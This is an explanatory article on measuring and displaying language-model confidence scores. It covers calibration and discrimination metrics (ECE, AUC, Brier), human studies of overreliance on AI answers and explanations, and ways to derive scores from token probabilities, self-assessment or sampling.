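# Displaying language-model confidence scores when the model's calibration is imperfect

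## What a confidence score is and when it is calibrated

A confidence score is a number, word or mark that indicates how likely an answer is to be correct. Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can display a score like "85% confident" under an answer. If the scores are reliable, readers can use them to decide which answers to accept and which to check. But the scores can be wrong, just as the answers can. For example, only 65 of every 100 answers marked "85%" might be correct. Readers can't detect this error from a single answer, because an 85% score is consistent with that answer being either right or wrong. To detect it, someone has to grade many answers and compare the results with the scores.

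Developers seldom find a published comparison of a model's confidence with its accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no figure for how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Developers who display a confidence score therefore have to measure that match themselves, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

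### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. A true answer can have a low probability because it is one of many ways to state the same fact, and the probability is divided among them. A popular misconception can have a high probability. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) note in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that nothing the model computes while generating an answer gives the probability that the whole answer is correct.

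The wording of an answer does not reliably show how likely it is to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper traces such answers to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from a huge collection of documents which text is probable. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has little basis for predicting one that occurs only once in the collection. If 20% of the birthdays occur exactly once, the expected error rate on birthday questions is at least 20%. Later training and testing then favour guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten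 chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average.

In a language model's answer, a guessed date has the same form and tone as a well-founded one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that products usually don't display the model's internal probabilities. Readers therefore have to judge from the language alone.

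### Calibration and discrimination

The usefulness of a confidence score depends on its calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match how often answers are correct, so about 80% of answers scored 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It is high when correct answers tend to get higher scores, even if the scores are too high or too low overall.

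In an invented example, a team gives its assistant 1,000 test questions. The assistant prints one of three confidence scores under each answer. The team then grades the answers and finds 720 correct.

| Score shown | Answers | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 492 | 108 | 82% |
| 80% | 300 | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| 60% | 100 | 48 | 52 | 48% |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 72% |

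The mean score is 87% and the accuracy is 72%, so the assistant is overconfident by 15 points on average. The usual summary of such errors is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between score and accuracy across score bands, weighted by band size:

ECE = Σ w · |p − q|

Here w is a band's share of all answers, p its score and q its accuracy. The example gives 0.6 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.15. This equals the average overconfidence only because all three bands err in the same direction. The formula uses absolute differences, so scores that are too high and scores that are too low add up instead of cancelling out. If scores vary continuously, the analyst first divides the range into bands, often ten of equal width, and uses the mean score in each as p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses this procedure as its main measure. The procedure's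 weakness is that different bands can give a different ECE for the same answers.

Real models can easily have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. The ECE, calculated from the probabilities of all four options, was between 0.04 and 0.10 before that training and between 0.11 and 0.42 afterwards in chat form, even though accuracy had gone up.

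ECE takes no account of whether the high scores sit on the right answers. For that there is the AUC, short for "area under the curve": the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random incorrect one, ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With C correct and I incorrect answers,

AUC = (H + ½T) / (C × I)

where H counts the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score and T the pairs with equal scores. The example has 720 × 280 = 201,600 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 93,984 of them, and 77,232 are ties. The AUC is therefore (93,984 + 38,616) / 201,600, or about 0.66, which is better than chance but not by a wide margin.

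The half for ties is easy to overlook. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) includes it in the definition, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the formula with a strict "greater than" and no term for ties. The two versions hardly differ when scores are finely graded. On a display with three possible marks, however, the strict version would give 0.47, and a builder who used it would conclude that the score was worse than a coin toss.

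### A score that does worse than a constant

The third measure, the Brier score, responds to both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the score s and the result y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (s − y)²

In the example, a correct answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum and an incorrect one adds 0.9025. The three bands add 98.7, 84.0 and 26.4, for a total of 209.1. Dividing by the 1,000 answers gives a Brier score of 0.209. The 108 wrong answers in the top band account for 97.5 of the total, nearly half.

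Now suppose the team discards the score and prints "72%" under every answer. The sum becomes 720 × 0.28² + 280 × 0.72² = 201.6, and the Brier score is 0.202. The constant has a better Brier score than the raw score, even though the raw score carries some information and the constant is the same for every answer.

A little algebra accounts for this. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works it out for scores that take a few fixed values. Within a band of score p and accuracy q, the mean squared difference is

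q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part disappears when p equals q. For the same reason, a forecaster who expects to be right with chance q gets the best expected Brier score by stating q and nothing else. Summing over the bands, with a for the overall accuracy, and rearranging gives

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

Statisticians call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is an error and should be small. Resolution measures how far the accuracies of the bands lie from the overall accuracy, and it should be large. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right. It equals the Brier score from always stating the overall accuracy, which *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes as "the score to beat". In the example, the sum is 0.0236 − 0.0161 + 0.2016 = 0.2091. Sorting the answers into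 better and worse bands lowers the score by 0.0161, and the inflated numbers on the bands raise it by 0.0236.

Alves and Vermeersch found the same result with real answers. They graded 10,705 answers from Gemma 2, a small open-weight model with two billion parameters, mostly to reading-comprehension questions; 81% were correct. Of the scores they tried, those from a classifier trained on the model's internal state discriminated best, with an AUC of 0.88, but their Brier score of 0.16 only tied with that of the constant score. Three classifiers using only the text had an AUC of 0.80 and Brier scores between 0.175 and 0.194, worse than the constant score. Their scores were too low, whereas those in the invented example are too high, and squared error penalises both.

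A Brier score should be compared with the score that a constant confidence would get on the same set of answers, because Brier scores also depend on how often the answers are right. An assistant that is nearly always wrong and reports confidence near zero would have an excellent Brier score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions. Its baseline was a program that guesses at random and labels each guess 25%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, which is a poor result. But the baseline's score is also lower than the 0.202 of the constant "72%", even though the program is wrong three times out of four.

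### How the two properties come apart

Calibration depends on the scores given to groups of answers, while discrimination depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Grimbly describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question, which gives it an ECE near zero but an AUC of 0.5. The opposite can happen with only two answers. If the right one scores 99% and the wrong one 95%, they are ranked correctly, but the second score is far too high.

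In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) warned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful forecasts are. The most useful forecasts are generally close to 0 or 100%, and a forecaster can match the observed frequencies without ever making one like that. In a sample of ten rain forecasts, rain fell on three occasions. The forecaster's varied probabilities scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (lower is better). Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so these figures are double the modern ones.

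Language models often look well calibrated because their confidence stays close to their overall accuracy, even when it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared two scores on 842 questions: stated confidence, which the model writes out when asked, and agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better expected calibration error (ECE), 0.037 against 0.070, because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. A builder choosing by ECE would therefore have picked stated confidence, even though it was less informative, with half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147).

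A score with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) can be much less useful for deciding which answers to release. Alves and Vermeersch asked what share of answers a company could release without human review if 90% of the released answers had to be correct. The share was 85.5% with a classifier on the model's internal state, which had an ECE of 0.22. With the model's stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.07, the company could release none, because no cut-off on that score reached the 90% target.

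A builder can correct miscalibrated scores with a recalibration map, a rule fitted on test questions that converts raw scores into observed accuracies. If the map keeps the answers in the same order, it doesn't change the AUC, so improving discrimination requires a score that ranks the answers differently.

### What the reader does with the score

A confidence display should be judged by how people act on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can count. People may have to use a system they distrust. Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, so a high rate of agreement with the assistant is weak evidence of appropriate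 reliance by itself.

A reader of the invented set who accepts every answer marked 95% and rejects all the others will accept 108 wrong answers and reject 228 right ones. Replacing the printed scores of 95, 80 and 60 with 82, 60 and 48 would change neither count if the reader still accepted only the top band, because that band would contain the same answers. Accepting the 80% band as well would add 180 right answers but also 120 wrong ones, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the team needs a score that discriminates better between right and wrong answers.

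Calibration affects where readers set the threshold for accepting an answer without checking it. A reader who requires at least a 90% chance that an answer is right would accept the 600 answers displayed with scores that high, and 18% of them would be wrong. With corrected scores, no answer would exceed 82%, so the same reader would check all 1,000. That is safer but saves no work, and a score that sorts the answers no better than this one cannot save any work at a 90% threshold.

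## How wording and length make readers overestimate an answer

Before readers see a score, they have some confidence in an answer based on how sure it sounds, how long it is and what reasons it gives. The score has to correct that impression, so a builder needs to know how far off the impression is. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by asking people how likely a model's answers were to be correct and comparing their estimates with the model's own probabilities.

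### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The calibration gap is how much readers' confidence in a model's answers differs in calibration from the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is how much the two differ in how well they distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Measuring either gap requires both the model's confidence and a reader's confidence in each answer.

The experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States, who each judged 40 answers. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions. The third, gpt-4o-mini, a small version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a word or two.

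For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the token probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to sum to one. The model's confidence was the probability of the letter it chose. The trivia questions had no fixed options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" relative to "false" as its confidence. The model also wrote an explanation for each answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but never the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

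In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in the models' default style. The table compares these participants' confidence with the models' (ECE is the expected calibration error).

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

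The discrimination gap was large for all three models, between 0.14 and 0.19. Readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two much better. The calibration gap was about as large for the two multiple-choice models but only 0.02 for the trivia model, partly because ECE ignores the direction of an error and the trivia model was somewhat underconfident. On a related measure that counts only overconfidence, the trivia model scored 0.008 and its readers scored 0.084.

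The readers' AUC may be slightly too low, because the formula printed in the paper counts ties as zero and readers may have given many answers the same round number.

Readers who thought they knew a subject were not noticeably better at judging answers about it. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 among people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% and 0.579 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

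### What wording and length do separately

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. Each version began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" that the answer was a given option, then continued at length, continued briefly, or stopped there. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34, and the bare statements nine. Another 179 people rated the answers. No one saw the same question twice, and the researchers rotated the versions so that each appeared with roughly the same mix of questions.

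The certainty of the wording strongly affected readers' confidence in an answer. With all three models, readers were least confident in answers worded as "not sure", more confident in those worded as "somewhat sure", and most confident in those worded as "sure".

Readers were also more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after the bare statement. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was 25 for long versus short explanations and more than 100 for short explanations versus bare statements. A value above 10 is strong evidence for a difference.

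The extra text did not help readers find the errors. Their mean AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference. Length therefore acts like an unintended confidence score that carries no information, so an assistant that habitually writes long answers raises readers' confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. The experiment can't show how far this effect goes, because its typical long explanation was shorter than many answers that assistants now give.

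Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities warrant. One is that developers train chat models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a result consistent with the second hypothesis. The chat models they tested assigned more confidence to an answer when the conversation presented it as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's, which worsened their calibration.

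### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since readers respond to "I am not sure", a developer can try to show those words only when the model's probability is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule that shows the "not sure" version of an answer when the probability is below a lower cut-off, the "sure" version when it is above an upper cut-off, and the "somewhat sure" version in between. For GPT-3.5, the cut-offs were 65% and 75%.

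Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. For GPT-3.5, the readers' AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694 and their ECE fell from 0.264 to 0.150. For PaLM2, the AUC rose to 0.652 and the ECE fell to 0.225. For the trivia model, the AUC rose to 0.689 and the ECE fell to 0.111, which was better than the model's own 0.141. The discrimination gap shrank to between 0.06 and 0.09. Readers improved because the matched wording gave them a coarse version of the model's probability, not because they had become better at judging the explanations.

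No participant used an assistant that followed this rule. Participants saw wordings unrelated to the model's probability, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the rule. People who used an assistant that followed the rule every day might learn to heed its expressions of doubt, or they might stop reading them.

The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than a builder should expect to get. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, which preserves a little over half of the improvement.

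Asking a model to sound unsure can also damage the explanation. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a muddled reason and ended by naming a different option as correct. In another experiment, with 81 people, the researchers had the models rewrite the default explanation in a more or less certain tone. The results were similar, with AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2. Rewriting is probably safer for a product, because the model starts from the reasons it has already given.

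Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own choices more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to replace them with correct ones. A reader with a search engine or a colleague to ask could use the same doubt to find a better answer, but the experiments did not test that.

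The size of the overestimate may not carry over to ordinary use either. The researchers chose questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so they included many more hard questions than usual. The trivia model got 85% of a 5,000-question sample right but only 63% of the 336 questions in the experiment. A reader who gave every answer an 80% chance of being right would be 17 points too high on the selected questions and 5 points too low on the larger sample. The discrimination gap is safer to generalise because it depends less on how often the model is right.

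### Explanations on puzzles and on logic questions

The three models are several generations old. The later experiments on explanations discussed here used newer models. They tested whether an explanation helps people decide, but did not measure both gaps again.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heat map of the image. They could revise their answer at each step. After they saw the AI answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed (3.66 to 3.61). After they saw the explanation, their confidence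 rose to 3.81, while their accuracy slipped to 48.8%.

A second study gave 100 other students ten puzzles each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw an AI answer, which was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. In groups of 20, students who saw a written explanation with the answer corrected 13 of 80 wrong answers (16.2%), while those who saw a list of probabilities for all the options corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). The difference in this rate among the groups with AI support was not statistically significant (p = .055). The gap may also have other causes, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the probabilities from a network built for image puzzles, and the researchers selected the puzzles for each group separately. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in all the groups with AI support, with no significant differences.

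The order reversed in the third study, which used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The study had 80 students, again in groups of 20, and ChatGPT-5 supplied correct answers to six out of ten questions.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
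| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group given the model's explanations was more accurate than the model, which scored 60%. Its advantage over each of the other groups was statistically significant. The evidence on error recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one of the two may be a copying error. Even this group left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

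The study compared unusually useful explanations with poor confidence scores, so it doesn't show that explanations beat scores on verbal questions in general. The scores were probabilities that ChatGPT-5 wrote out when asked, and they were often very high for wrong answers. The explanations were unusually useful because the researchers had asked for a sentence or two on every option, including those the model rejected.

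### When a reader can check an explanation

An explanation can help a reader catch an error if checking it is easier than solving the problem. The logic questions meet this condition because the passage contains everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check each sentence of the explanation against it. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate a verbal description back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. For a question about someone's birthday, an explanation only adds more claims from the same source. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their results, but they could not test it because their two tasks also differed in the model, the type of explanation and the quality of the probabilities.

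Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who mostly could not check the answers themselves. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge answers to very hard science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

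| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The figures support this only for one-sided explanations, and only weakly. Readers who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) when readers saw the answer alone and lowest (40.9%) when they saw arguments for and against it.

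Arguments for and against also reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by seven points. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance can easily produce a difference of that size. The format is worth testing in a product, but this study does not establish that it works.

The results also varied with whether readers thought they could solve the problem themselves. When people said they knew the answer at once, 80.0% of their judgments were correct with the bare answer and 61.5% with arguments for and against. When they thought they might solve the problem given time, 47.4% were correct with the bare answer and 64.0% with the arguments. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who can solve a problem doesn't need an explanation, while someone who knows part of the method can use one to find the weak step.

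Experts can misjudge explanations as well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams. Each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. The share of correct answers rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Teams made few reliance errors. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the possible cases, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%.

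Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best predictors of whether the AI system was right, but the players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. References to specific clues in the question predicted both correctness and the players' choices. The study was observational, so easier questions may have produced better explanations. Still, a reader can check a reference to a clue in seconds, unlike a confident tone.

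### Explanations that persuade

An explanation may persuade readers even if they can't check it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income, using a short table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o. One group saw no explanation of the prediction, and the others saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

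Accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. People followed the AI prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it stood alone. More persuasive language did not increase this effect, and reliance seemed to fall back with the extreme style. Having an explanation at all mattered more than how forcefully it was worded, which agrees with the length experiment, since the explanations were of similar length in all three styles.

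In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of the additional reliance occurred when the prediction was wrong. That would explain why people followed the model more without becoming more accurate. The finding needs confirmation in a study designed to test it.

Asking users whether they like or trust an explanation will not reveal this problem. In the study by Palod and colleagues, readers who found the model's full reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. Readers who found it unhelpful judged 66.7% correctly. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people choose the more trustworthy of two responses from systems that answer from retrieved documents, first without explanations and then with them. Their choices did not always match the objective quality of the responses. A builder who uses user ratings to choose between explanation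 styles may well choose the more persuasive one.

### The same wording in other languages

A wording that works in English may have a different effect in translation. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer exam questions in five languages and include an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer. Among GPT-4o's answers with a strong expression of certainty, such as "I am 100% sure", 11% were wrong in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

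One study recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard trivia question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. When the wording was strong, participants relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual readers also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese. Hedges are a normal part of polite Japanese, so readers may see them as weaker signs of doubt. Translating "I think" word for word may therefore lose much of the warning.

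The paper multiplies the two rates to estimate an "overreliance risk", the chance that, when a model uses a strong expression, its answer is wrong and the reader relies on it. For GPT-4o, this risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Nobody observed this behaviour directly. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia, and the calculation assumes that readers rely on strong expressions equally often whether the answer is right or wrong.

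The study also notes that people tend to rely on statements with no confidence wording even more than on those that express strong certainty. Leaving out the wording therefore leads readers to treat an answer as certain.

### Readers who would have said "I don't know"

In many products, readers must not only judge an AI answer but also decide whether to give an answer at all, and an AI answer on the screen changes that decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for an AI answer.

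In another of the experiments, people's mean confidence in their own answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Financial incentives helped only a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder at every question, they declined to answer 41% of the time without AI and 8% of the time with it. Refusals also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake.

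Marcoccia and colleagues showed that people's confidence can more than double when they have access to AI answers that are almost all false. The loss of accuracy follows from the design, because they chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong, so it can't be generalized to other assistants. With a model that is usually right, it would often be sensible to use its answer instead of saying "I don't know", but they did not test that case.

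A low confidence score helps only if the reader can act on it. If the interface offers only a box for an answer, a reader who doubts the AI answer may enter it anyway. Buttons for "not sure" or "check this" at least let readers express that doubt, although the participants in these experiments were free to decline and seldom did.

### What to measure before adding a score

Before adding a confidence score, a designer should measure how confident readers are in answers shown without one, using answers as long as those the product gives. The published figures can't replace this measurement because they come from other models, other readers and questions chosen to be hard.

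The sample should be a random selection of real questions, so that it includes the usual share of easy ones, with the answers graded in advance. People from the intended audience read each answer as the product displays it, including any explanation but without a confidence score, and estimate from 0 to 100% how likely it is to be correct. A second group does the same with the answers cut to a sentence or two. If the product appears in several languages, each language needs its own readers. The first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues used groups of about 40 people with 40 answers each, which is a reasonable guide to size.

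A separate group should do the task itself, choosing whether to accept, check, replace or decline each answer. It is better not to ask this group for confidence ratings. In the film experiments, people without AI declined only 17% of the time when they also had to rate their confidence, and the researchers suspected the ratings had encouraged them to guess.

Three results from the rating groups are useful:

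- Mean confidence minus accuracy, which gives the size and direction of the overestimate. In the invented set of 1,000 answers, the team would compare readers' mean confidence with the 72% that are correct, not with the 87% that the assistant prints on average.
- The readers' AUC, calculated for each person with ties counting half. The invented assistant's score has an AUC of 0.66. If readers reach about the same value from the text alone, the score may have little to add. If they are near 0.59, as in the experiments with default explanations, it has more to offer.
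- The difference between the full and the shortened answers. If the full text raises confidence but not AUC, the team can reduce the overestimate by cutting the text, before it displays any score at all.

The task group also provides the share of wrong answers that people accept and the share of right answers that they reject, both of which a confidence score has to reduce. When the team later tests the display, it should keep the answer text the same, because a change in length alone can shift readers' confidence.

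## Choosing where the score comes from

Once a team knows how much readers overestimate the accuracy of the model's answers, it needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones better than readers do. The score can come from the model's token probabilities, from asking the model about its own answer, from repeated answers to the same question, or from extra training. The choice depends on what the provider makes available and how many claims an answer contains.

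### Token probabilities over fixed choices

When a model has to choose among fixed options, such as the letters A to D or the labels on a complaints form, the software can compute a score from the probabilities the model already assigns to those options. It rescales them to sum to one, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Suppose A has 0.60, B 0.15, C 0.04 and D 0.01. These add up to 0.80, because the model could also have begun its answer with another word, so the score for A is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

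Token probabilities tend to rank answers better than the confidence a model states in its reply. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using four models that answered without a reasoning phase. Token probabilities had an AUC between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated percentages between 0.51 and 0.68. The evidence on calibration is more mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work in which the stated confidence of chat models was sometimes better calibrated than their raw probabilities. Grimbly found the two about equally calibrated on exam questions in English, but stated confidence was worse in African languages, with an expected calibration error of 0.56 compared with 0.43 for token probabilities.

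Free text is harder to score this way. Multiplying the token probabilities gives longer texts lower scores, so a hundred tokens at 0.99 each score only 0.37. The usual remedy is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which brings the score back to 0.99. But if one of the hundred tokens is a date with a probability of 0.1, the corrected score only drops to 0.97, because the other 99 tokens outweigh it.

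Many builders can't get token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why they were missing and was told that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, on the same forum, another developer got them with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after asking for output in a fixed data format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page on using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the token-probability field as always empty. Support changes, so a team should send a test request before designing a display around token probabilities.

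Even when a reasoning model returns token probabilities, the probability of the final answer letter may carry little information about the model's confidence, because the model has usually reached an answer during its reasoning and only copies it in the last step.

### Asking whether the answer is true

For a short free-text answer, a builder can use the method that Steyvers and colleagues applied to their trivia questions. The builder asks the model in a second call whether its own answer is true, and the score is the probability of "true" relative to "false". Researchers call this score P(True). It requires one extra short call and still needs token probabilities, but only for a single word. The question is about the answer's truth, so the score does not drop merely because the same fact could have been worded differently.

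Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True) with two forms of stated confidence, a phrase from a seven-step scale and a percentage, in six open-weight chat models. They asked about each of the four options in every exam question separately. The average ECE was 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for the phrase and 0.61 for the percentage. Because three quarters of the options were wrong, these figures mostly measure how much confidence the models assign to wrong answers. A builder scoring answers that are mostly right should see smaller errors. P(True) beat the percentage in all six models, but it can still do badly in a small one, with an ECE of 0.65 in the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

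### Asking for a percentage or a phrase

Stated confidence works with any model and any kind of answer, and uses a few extra tokens. That makes it the default for closed models. However, the numbers are often coarse. In Kumaran's test, Gemma 4 wrote "100" for more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions, so the scores could hardly be used to rank those answers.

If the model expresses its confidence as a phrase such as "somewhat high", someone has to decide what number the phrase stands for. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven phrases evenly from 0 to 1, which made "somewhat high" 67%. Answers with that label may not be right 67% of the time, so a team should replace the number with the accuracy it observes for that phrase on its own questions.

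Asking for confidence can also change the answer. Grimbly's models chose the same option with and without the request on only 73% of the questions in African languages. If a product generates the answer with one prompt and the score with another, the second prompt should include the displayed answer so that the score refers to what the reader sees. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats a model's stated confidence as a single noisy observation.

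### Sampling several answers

A builder with access only to text can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten replies give 1912, two give 1913 and one gives 1921, the score for 1912 is 70%. With names or sentences, the software first has to group replies that mean the same thing, usually by asking a model to compare them. A common variant, semantic entropy, measures how widely the replies spread over the groups:

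H = −Σ p · ln p

Here p is the share of replies in each group. The example gives 0.80, and ten identical replies would give 0.

Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer, plus the cost of comparing them. The extra expense can be worthwhile. In the test by Ghosh and colleagues, agreement among ten samples had twice the resolution of stated confidence. The method suits short answers such as names, dates and numbers.

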